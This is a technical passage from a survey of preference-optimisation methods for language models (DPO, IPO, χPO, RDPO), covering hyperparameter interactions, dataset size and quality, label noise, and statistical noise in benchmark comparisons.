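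Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the contrast on a toy problem with three options and no language model. The data contained each pair once, and one option won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put nearly all the probability on that option at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when the regularisation was strong.

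### How well the argument carries over to language models

The argument describes the optimum, and a language model's training run usually stops far short of it. In the toy problem, Adam had a learning rate of 0.01, so each of the three parameters could move by up to 180, enough for a probability ratio of e^180. A DPO run of 469 updates at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶ lets each weight move far less, although a language model has billions of weights that can move together. β still matters in such a run because it determines how early the pull weakens. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit this kind of overfitting.

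The derivation also treats every prompt separately, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose labellers prefer the more detailed answer in 80% of similar pairs. Each pair has only one label, so its preference looks certain, but the updates from the other 20% partly cancel those favouring more detail. A model that can't tell the pairs apart converges to a finite reward difference of log 4, or about 1.4. This effect weakens if the model makes enough passes over the data to memorise individual pairs.

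In IPO, a smaller τ can correct the badly ranked pairs that *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* describes, but it also raises the target margin for every other pair. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 50, τ must be below 0.01 to correct the order, and the target margin is then more than 50 even for pairs that were already in the right order.

The IPO optimum also depends on which responses the labellers compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the optimum as a function of the preferences, the reference model and the way the pairs were sampled. Suppose response A beats B 60% of the time and a weak response C 90% of the time, while B beats C 60% of the time. A's win probability is about 0.3 higher than B's if nearly all opponents are C, but only about 0.1 higher if nearly all are B. At τ = 0.1, the log-odds of A against B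 shift by about 3 in the first dataset and 1 in the second, even though the preferences are the same in both.

The IPO paper tested the method only on toy problems, and later results with language models are mixed. IPO drifted less than DPO at the same β in the summarisation runs of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues list it among the methods most sensitive to the learning rate. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, trained IPO from three starting models and single it out as a strong baseline for one of them, Llama 3.1 8B. These results don't show IPO consistently beating a well-tuned DPO. The IPO paper's argument is sound about where DPO would end up with unlimited training, but it is much weaker as a prediction about a single epoch.

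### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, attribute the problem to the KL divergence itself. It averages the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so a response that has become a million times more likely adds only 13.8 times its probability under $\pi$ to the divergence. The χ²-divergence averages the ratio itself, apart from constants, so the same response adds a million times its probability.

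Huang and colleagues prefer the χ² divergence because it limits a reward model's average error on the trained model's responses to at most about √(1 + χ²) times its typical error on the reference model's responses. KL divergence gives no comparable bound. When rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, the optimum under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 485 million times more likely than it was under the reference model. Adding a χ² term of equal weight limits the increase to roughly 20-fold.

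Their method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. With ρ = π/$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each response,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\phi(\rho_c) - \phi(\rho_r)]\big), \qquad \phi(\rho) = \rho + \log \rho$$

DPO uses log ρ alone. χPO also clips the expression inside σ to a fixed range.

A small example from the paper shows the danger of a KL penalty. For one prompt, the reference model gives a decent answer, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs. One rare answer is excellent (reward 1). The other is worthless (reward 0), as are all the remaining answers. The learner has all of this information except which rare answer is excellent.

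With n = 10,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong, these are the resulting probabilities:

| | DPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.1 | χPO, β = 0.05 | χPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent answer | 31% | 98% | over 99% | 96% |
| Worthless rare answer | 69% | 1.5% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

Halving β to 0.05 makes DPO's small error severe. It also makes every answer in the data less likely than it was under the reference model, the likelihood displacement that practitioners see in real DPO runs. Huang and colleagues attribute the displacement in this case to the restricted set of possible rewards, which lets the learner extrapolate to answers it has never seen. Because of this extrapolation, sharing weights across prompts can hurt as well as help.

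Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any model whose responses the data cover adequately, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of preference pairs. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on how well the data cover every model it could reach. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, responses sampled from the reference model, bounded implicit rewards and a model class that contains the optimum. χPO still requires a choice of β. One part of the error bound is proportional to β and another to 1/(βn), so the best β shrinks as 1/√n, and four times as many pairs would halve it. Huang and colleagues know of no way to find the exact value from the data.

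The added term also has a much larger effect on a response that has become more likely than on one that has become less likely. In the running example, where the chosen response gained 5 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 8, φ(ρ_c) − φ(ρ_r) is 161 instead of DPO's 13, so the loss gives little further push to separate the two responses. If they had instead lost 4 and 17, the difference would be 13.02, almost exactly DPO's value, and χPO would give practically no extra protection even though both responses had become less likely.

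Huang and colleagues tested both methods with Pythia 1B on the Reddit summarisation task, using three seeds and the same learning rate. The table gives percentage win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o, with standard errors over the seeds.

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
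| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

χPO and DPO are tied at one epoch and β = 0.05, which Huang and colleagues regard as a standard choice for DPO. The large gaps appear where DPO has too little regularisation or trains for too long. Because χPO adds a term to DPO's penalty, the same β keeps the model closer to the reference, and the measured KL divergence was much lower. Part of χPO's robustness at β = 0.005 is therefore due to stronger regularisation. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates a tenfold reduction in β on this task, but it doesn't show that χPO beats DPO when both have their best β and learning rate.

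### Sweeps on larger models

Viano and colleagues start from the observation that many preference datasets also contain a rating for each response. Their method RDPO (Rating DPO) uses the gap Δ between the two ratings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[m - \frac{\Delta}{\beta_1}\Big]\Big)$$

The new coefficient β₁ controls the influence of the ratings roughly as β controls that of the preferences. A smaller β₁ lets the ratings move the model further from the reference. For a pair with a rating gap of 2, the target margin in the loss shifts by 2 at β₁ = 1, by 20 at β₁ = 0.1 and by 250 at β₁ = 0.008. As β₁ grows, the loss approaches that of ordinary DPO.

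Viano and colleagues swept β₁ on Zephyr 7B with β fixed at 0.1 and the learning rate at 1×10⁻⁶, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval.

| β₁ | Win rate (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 23.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.025 | 17.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.008 | 15.2 | 1.3 |
| SFT model, no preference training | 15.1 | 1.3 |

These win rates are probably against GPT-4, as in some of the paper's other plots. The paper labels them as win rates against the reference model, but that model is the SFT model in the last row, which should score about 50% against itself.

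Only the middle of the range gives a clear gain. At β₁ = 1, preference training appears to have made the model worse, and at 0.008 it made no measurable difference. β₁ = 0.1 beats the neighbouring value, 0.025, by 5.6 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gap. The standard errors don't include variation between training seeds. Results for a second method in the same paper, which uses a different coefficient for the ratings, ranged from 2.4% to 23.5% across five values of that coefficient.

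Viano and colleagues used β₁ = 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B without a new sweep. On SmolLM2 1.7B, the best value was 0.005, twenty times lower and below every value they had tried on Zephyr. They suspect that model size affects how far one should trust the ratings, but SmolLM2 and Zephyr also come from different model families, so size is only one possible cause. They also retuned the baselines, whose best settings changed at the smaller scale too.

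The best β can change even when the starting model and the data stay the same. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, first train a model with DPO or SimPO. They then go back to the SFT model and train it again with DPO on the same pairs, using the model from the first round as the reference. These are the best values of β that they found for DPO with each reference model:

| Starting model | SFT model as reference | DPO-trained reference | SimPO-trained reference |
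|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base with SFT | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base with SFT | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

For the Qwen base model, the best β rises 40-fold when a trained model replaces the SFT model as the reference. This may be because a larger β lets the trained reference change how much weight each pair gets in the gradient. In ordinary DPO, every margin m starts at zero, so all pairs start with equal weight. With a trained reference, a pair whose margin rose by 13 in the first round starts at m = −13, and a pair whose margin fell by 5 starts at m = 5. At β = 0.1 the first pair has about twice the weight of the second from the first update, but at β = 0.005 it has only 5% more. Pan and colleagues want this reweighting because it favours pairs the model has shown it can learn, but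 it has little effect unless β is fairly large. A strong pull towards the reference also does less harm when the reference is already a better model.

The second round raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points on average. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ordinary DPO scored 36.3% after one epoch and 35.2% after two, while the two-round method scored 39.3%.

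In Huang and colleagues' experiment, DPO on Pythia 1B lost most of its comparisons at β = 0.005, but the same β was best for two of the four models here. Summaries are short, so their margins stay small and a β of 0.005 hardly restrains them, whereas the longer answers in UltraFeedback build up larger margins. Differences in model size and learning rate probably contribute too. Such shifts are one reason for methods that adapt β automatically.

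### How β and the learning rate trade off

The learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the margins can grow, while β determines how soon the pairs stop pushing them up. A simple model shows how the two combine. Let s be the margin that a typical pair would reach if it kept its initial pull throughout the run. It is proportional to the learning rate. If the growth of the margin slows in proportion to the pair's weight, then dm/ds = 2σ(−βm), and integrating gives

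$$m + \frac{e^{\beta m} - 1}{\beta} = 2s$$

The table gives the final margin for a run with s = 10 and for one with ten times the learning rate.

| β | Final margin, s = 10 | Final margin, s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.8 | 79 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 9.1 |

Suppose the win rate peaks at an intermediate distance from the reference model, as it does in the hump-shaped curves against KL divergence, and that the peak corresponds to a margin of about 9.5. A sweep of β would then select 0.01 at the lower learning rate and 0.5 at the higher one, and each value would be far from the best choice at the other learning rate.

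Measured sensitivity to either β or the learning rate likewise depends on the value of the other. At the lower learning rate, a 50-fold change in β changes the margin by a factor of about 2, so β looks unimportant. At the higher rate, the same change in β changes the margin by a factor of almost 9. Similarly, DPO will look much less sensitive to the learning rate in a sweep at β = 0.5 than in one at β = 0.01.

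In real runs, Adam partly compensates when all gradients shrink, so margins at high β would grow further than in the table. A high learning rate can also damage the model's text at any margin, so two configurations with the same final margin may differ in quality.

Huang and colleagues' results provide a partial check, since extra epochs also let the policy move further from the reference model. For χPO, β = 0.05 was 5.9 points better than β = 0.005 after one epoch but 3.6 points worse after four. The best β thus seems to depend on training length, though the 3.6-point gap is only twice its standard error. The reversal also contradicts the simple model, in which longer training favours a higher β.

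Tuning one setting at a time is nevertheless common because it takes fewer training runs. Pan and colleagues, who searched more thoroughly than most, first tried seven values of β at a learning rate of 6×10⁻⁷ and then tried four other rates for the best two. That covers 15 of the 35 possible combinations. If a β of 0.2 worked well only at a rate of 1×10⁻⁶, the first stage would have eliminated it. With the SFT model as reference, two of their four best values were 0.005, the lowest β they tried. The simple model would predict this if 6×10⁻⁷ is a low rate for the models they trained.

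## The size and quality of the preference dataset

Dataset size interacts with the learning rate and β because it sets the number of updates per epoch. More pairs also provide more evidence about what labellers prefer and usually cover more prompts. An experiment that only adds data therefore cannot separate these effects.

### Evidence, coverage and training steps

Halving the standard error of an estimated reward difference takes four times as many labels. For example, if the true reward difference between a detailed answer and a short one is 1, a share p = 0.73 of labels favour the detailed answer. The difference estimated from n labels then has a standard error of about 1/√(np(1−p)), which is 0.23 with 100 labels and 0.11 with 400.

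Some pairs are more informative than others. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, prove matching upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained model falls short of the best attainable one. The choice of pairs affects both bounds through a single matrix, which measures how precisely the labels determine the relevant parameters. They therefore recommend generating many responses, which is cheap, and paying to label only the most informative pairs.

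Extra preference pairs may add little if they cover the same prompts. In a sonnet-writing test, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* compared 65 pairs on 65 prompts with 325 pairs on 65 prompts. The smaller set improved on the SFT model by 0.28 points of chrF, a measure of character overlap with reference texts, and the larger set didn't improve on it. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a method that learns from labels stating which of two preferences is stronger. Accuracy declined as the number of such labels derived from the same pairs rose to 16 times the number of pairs.

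According to a coverage theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a DPO update leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response can't appear in any preference pair. In a real network, the update does change that probability because responses share weights, but it doesn't reliably increase it.

The number of updates is the easiest effect to overlook. These are three runs at batch size 128:

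| Pairs | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1 | 117 |
| 60,000 | 1 | 469 |
| 15,000 | 4 | 469 |

When two runs each train for one epoch and one has four times as much data, the larger run also gets four times as many updates, so its weights can move four times as far. A difference in results may therefore arise because the smaller run stopped too early or the larger run over-optimised. Holding the number of updates constant removes this problem, but the smaller run then sees each pair four times, which adds a risk of memorisation. Researchers comparing dataset sizes therefore have to state whether they held epochs or updates constant, and ideally they retune the learning rate at each size.

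*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, treats dataset size as a hyperparameter. Its developers trained with DPO for one epoch and swept dataset size together with the learning rate because they had found early stopping important. In such a sweep, a smaller dataset can perform best because it ends the run sooner.

### How much M comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues separate the amount of data from the amount of optimisation. They find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest average KL divergence from the starting model that training allows.

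They derive it in a simplified model. There is a pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward R drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. The starting model chooses without knowing the rewards, so it earns μ on average. A learner that has seen M comparisons may choose differently within the budget K, and its average gain Δ satisfies

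$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The KL part of the proof uses a standard inequality. For any function f, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. Set f = t(R − μ) for some positive t. Because the starting model's choices are independent of the rewards, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. This gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

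$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data part counts responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM are candidates for a given prompt. The learner knows nothing about the others, so each of them has an expected reward of μ. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the largest value of R − μ among the compared candidates, or zero if none is positive. Now $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ over those candidates, and its average is at most (1 + 2pM)$e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Since the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, taking logarithms gives

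$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

Choosing the best t as before yields σ√(2 log(1+2pM)).

The growth is slow because the best of a larger sample is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one. Noisy labels aren't the cause, since this part of the argument would hold even if the learner knew the exact reward of every compared response.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a learner can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound when M and K are large. The learner compares every pair among about √(2M) responses and picks the highest-ranked one. Noisy labels don't change the gain's rate of growth, but the learner needs more comparisons before the noise averages out.

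The table gives the limit when data is the constraint, in units of σ.

| Comparisons M | p = 1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 4.45 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √log M by about 12%. The exact bound rises by 11% at p = 1 and by 20% at p = 0.01, where few comparisons are relevant to any one prompt. If the KL budget is the constraint, the extra data doesn't raise the limit, which at K = 5 and p = 1 is 3.16 in every row. Making full use of ten times as much data requires raising K by only log 10, or 2.3.

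### Testing the law with reward models

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and these were divided into 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs, enlarging the training set by adding prompts with all 300 of their pairs. They then applied best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n.

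For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation between ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The figure for √log M ranged from 94.7% to 99.2% across three proxy sizes, exact and noisy labels, and two optimisation methods. The second method, policy tilting, reweights a fixed set of responses by the exponential of their proxy reward.

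The evidence that growth is slow is strong, but the exact form of the growth is less certain. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than one in √log M when the labels were noisy. With exact labels, √log M fit the two larger proxies better. Each fit had a free intercept, so the fits test the shape of the growth but not the predicted 12%.

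The number of updates also grows with the data in this design. Each proxy made one pass at a batch size of 600, so the smallest run took one update, on two prompts, and the largest took 500 updates. All runs used a learning rate chosen in pilots with 75,000 comparisons. Some of the early growth may therefore reflect undertrained proxies. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes over 2,000 comparisons barely helped a reward model, which suggests that undertraining isn't the whole explanation, but a run with one update is a more extreme case.

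The simplified model assumes that rewards are normally distributed and independent, but on four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, they were skewed towards low values. Independence is the more serious assumption, because it means that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Taken literally, the model would predict no gain on the test prompts, because their responses were all new. It makes more sense if each "response" stands for a type of answer that recurs across prompts, but then M and p are hard to measure. The main evidence for logarithmic growth is therefore the experiment, although the theorem gives a reason to expect it.

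None of the experiments trains a language model with DPO or reinforcement learning, and none uses human labels. The upper bound applies to any way of using the comparisons, including DPO, but only within the simplified model. Experiments are still needed to show how DPO's gains grow with the number of pairs.

### Small subsets and better datasets

Slow growth would explain why small subsets often do well. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks and found that they often came close to their best performance with smaller subsets of the training data. In the data-limited bound at p = 1, 6,000 pairs support 90% of the gain that 60,000 pairs do. But performance could also stay flat as the dataset grows if the runs with more data took more updates and over-optimised.

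In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, starting from a 13-billion-parameter SFT model that scored 56.8 on average. To compare DPO with PPO, they later cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, which also happened to test the effect of dataset size.

| Dataset | Full size | DPO, all pairs | DPO, 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
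| StackExchange | 500,000 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 59.2 | 58.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

Removing between 62% and 88% of the pairs lowered scores by 0.3 to 1.1 points, and the reduced UltraFeedback still beat all three full datasets. HelpSteer reached 58.0 with only 9,270 pairs. The labels also affected scores. Choosing responses by the average of UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 when using its overall rating.

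Ivison and colleagues concluded that better data brings larger gains than a better algorithm. On the five datasets where they tested both algorithms, PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average, while DPO's score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 depending on the dataset. That range exaggerates the contrast because it compares the best dataset with the worst, but two of the five picked at random still differ by 2.9 points on average, about four times the gap between PPO and DPO. These results come from one older starting model, so the ratio may be different for current models.

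*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) continued this line of work by training two newer models on five open DPO datasets using the same training procedure. Keeping the procedure fixed makes the datasets easier to compare, but it can favour the dataset whose size and noise suit the chosen settings. Since 2024, researchers have also studied what makes a preference pair useful.

### The gap between chosen and rejected responses

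Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a preference pair can improve a model that already writes better answers than either response, because what matters is the difference in quality between the two. In a toy test, they used a three-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The pairs rewarded having more headings without setting a limit, so the experiment also shows how easily DPO can overshoot.

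One experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote the chosen responses, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on Tülu 3's original preference data, which had responses from much larger models and ratings from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0.

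Geng and colleagues studied the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses by building 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and having GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. Training on responses from the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, paired with those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model left the trained model worse than its starting point. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell in these runs, and the researchers suspect that training made the model less likely to give answers better than its own.

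*Olmo 3* applied the idea to reasoning models. Further SFT on answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lowered performance, but DPO on pairs of those answers and worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model raised the average over ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7.

Pan, Cai and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model and concluded that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. When the gap was nearly constant, better chosen responses raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

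These findings conflict less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues also found that a wider gap stops helping after a point, and the gaps that Pan, Cai and colleagues tested may all have been past that point. The two studies used different raters, so their gap sizes aren't comparable. The studies also emphasise different outcomes. In the comparison where the AlpacaEval score rose by 8.7 points, accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose by only 0.7. Chosen responses from a stronger model may mostly improve what an AlpacaEval judge rewards, while a modest gap is enough for much of the improvement on other benchmarks.

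Geng and colleagues also explain why such training works best at a certain length. They study a linear classifier trained to prefer a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. With their simplified loss, the average update always points from the weaker teacher's parameters to the stronger one's. Part of that direction leads towards the correct classifier, and the rest reflects the teachers' errors. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, with all errors unrelated, accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, returns to 80% at about twice the distance to the peak, and drops to 71% at 13 times that distance. The gain is tiny, but the rise and fall in accuracy resembles that of real DPO runs.

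### How wrong labels become memorised

Random label errors weaken the preference signal. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer detailed answers, and random errors reverse a fifth of the labels. The share of labels favouring detailed answers falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the reward difference that fits it falls from 1.39 to 0.75. With unlimited data, DPO would converge to a little over half the original margin, as if β had nearly doubled.

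With limited data and repeated epochs, the model can go on to fit the labelling errors. The pair weights in the DPO loss, which are proportional to σ(−βm), make this more likely. If 10% of labels are wrong, and training has brought βm to 3 on the correctly labelled pairs and −3 on the others, the weight is 0.047 for a correct pair and 0.953 for a wrong one. The wrong pairs then account for 69% of the total weight, up from 10% at the start of training.

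During a single pass over the data, each mislabeled pair contributes one update, and the many similar pairs with correct labels largely cancel it. On later passes, the model has already learned the general preference, so the easiest way to reduce the loss further is to fit details specific to each mislabeled pair, such as an unusual phrase or a name.

The direct evidence suggests that label noise does fairly little harm, at least in a single pass. In the noisy version of Aouad and colleagues' experiment, 33.6% of labels differed from the exact ones, and the gold reward still followed the same trend. Geng and colleagues labelled pairs by which model had written each response. These labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs, and retraining with GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. However, the noise in the first experiment fell mostly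 on close pairs, and the disagreements in the second probably did too. A wrong label does little damage on a close pair, so errors on clear-cut pairs should hurt more.

Evidence on repeated epochs is harder to interpret. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, DPO's win rate fell as the number of epochs rose, but the longer runs also moved further from the reference model. To isolate the effect of memorisation, one would compare four passes over 15,000 pairs with one pass over 60,000, using the same number of prompts and the same learning-rate schedule.

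### Why settings from a small set may not transfer

Practitioners often tune hyperparameters on a subset of the data to save compute. One epoch over 60,000 pairs takes 12 times as many updates as one over 5,000, so the same learning rate lets each weight move 12 times as far. Under the law for reward optimisation at p = 1, the KL budget that the data supports rises only from 9.2 to 11.7. The two measures of distance aren't directly comparable, but a learning rate that was barely low enough for the subset is likely to be too high for the full run.

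The best β probably changes as well. Pan, Cai and colleagues show that if the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

A harmless phrase that occurs in 100 responses could easily appear in 60 chosen and 40 rejected ones by chance. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of responses with that phrase by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the phrase occurs in 10,000 responses, an equally unlikely split is 5,100 to 4,900, and the factor is only 1.5. Raising β to 0.5 lowers the factor for the 100 responses to 2.25. A short training run stops well before this optimum, but the calculation shows why a small dataset needs stronger regularisation. This is in line with Huang and colleagues' result that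 the best β for χPO shrinks as the dataset grows.

A pilot run on a small dataset can select a learning rate and a β that are both too high for the full dataset. The two errors partly offset each other, because a high β makes each pair's gradient shrink sooner. The full run may therefore look acceptable even though a better combination was never tried. Running the pilot at two dataset sizes would at least show whether the best values rise or fall as the dataset grows.

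## When a small benchmark gain is noise

In a sweep over learning rates, β values or dataset sizes, the best benchmark score is often only a point or two above the next. Two equally good models can score that far apart by chance, because scores depend on the prompts in the benchmark, the responses the models happen to sample, the training seed and the judge's mistakes. Reporting only the highest score makes some of this noise look like a gain.

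### How large a gap the prompts can resolve

AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts stand for all the prompts people might send a model, and a different 805 would give a somewhat different win rate. If the judge scores each prompt as a win or a loss, a win rate p on n prompts has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a win rate of 25%, the standard error is 1.53 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that the formula tends to overstate the error when scores are fractions, such as when a judge gives a probability instead of a verdict. The length-controlled win rate comes from a regression, so its standard error has to be calculated separately.

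The difference between two win rates is noisier than either one. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.53 = 2.16 points. The measured win rates of two equally good models would then differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time.

Before running a comparison, one can calculate how many prompts it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, the number is

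$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one prompt. For two unrelated sets of verdicts near 25%, V is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Detecting a 2-point gap then takes about 7,400 prompts, nine times as many as AlpacaEval 2 has.

Pairing reduces this number. Both models answer the same prompts, so one can subtract their scores prompt by prompt. Prompts on which both models win or both lose contribute zero, so when the gap is small, V is the share of prompts on which the verdicts differ.

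| Share of prompts with different verdicts | Correlation between the models' scores | Standard error of the gap, 805 prompts | Gap detectable with 805 prompts | Prompts needed for a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 0 | 2.2 points | 6.0 points | 7,400 |
| 18.8% | 0.5 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points | 3,700 |
| 7.5% | 0.8 | 1.0 points | 2.7 points | 1,500 |

Miller calls the reduction "free" because models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. In his worked example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The example assumes no noise from response sampling, so benchmarks that grade sampled text need more questions.

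### Randomness in the responses

When a model samples its responses, a second attempt at the same prompt can turn a loss into a win. Miller splits the variance of a score s on a randomly chosen prompt into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$$

Here x is the model's average score on a prompt over many responses, and σ² is the variance of individual responses' scores around that average. If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6, so response sampling causes two thirds of the variance. Averaging over K responses per prompt divides the second part by K. Two responses per prompt reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but the reduction cannot exceed two thirds.

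Suppose response sampling accounts for half the variance at a 25% win rate. Then the difference between two AlpacaEval 2 runs of the same model has a standard error of 1.5 points, even though the prompts are identical. Sampling also limits how much pairing can help. Under this assumption, the scores of even two copies of one model correlate at only 0.5, so the last row of the table is unattainable unless each model answers every prompt several times.

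*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, likewise warns that one model's scores can differ from each other by more than a reported gap between two models. It adds, citing Miller, that standard errors can be more than three times too small when they ignore repeated sampling of the same item. But Miller's factor of three comes from a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where questions about the same passage aren't independent. Treating ten responses to each of 805 prompts as 8,050 independent observations is the same mistake and also makes the standard error too small.

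Miller advises against using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, to reduce noise in benchmark scores. It removes the randomness of sampling by giving the same response every time, but it can increase the variance between questions. Suppose a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding turns every chance above one half into a certain success and every chance below it into a certain failure. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance with one sampled answer per question. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't reduce the total variance in this example, and averaging over extra responses can no longer reduce it either.

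### Randomness in training

A score difference between two trained models doesn't establish a difference between their methods, because each method would have produced a different model with another seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested this by changing only the seed, which determined the starting values of a LoRA matrix and the order of the data. The benchmark was fixed and decoding was greedy, so all the variation came from training. That variation was roughly twice the ±3.4 points that the paper attributes to the choice of 1,000 test items.

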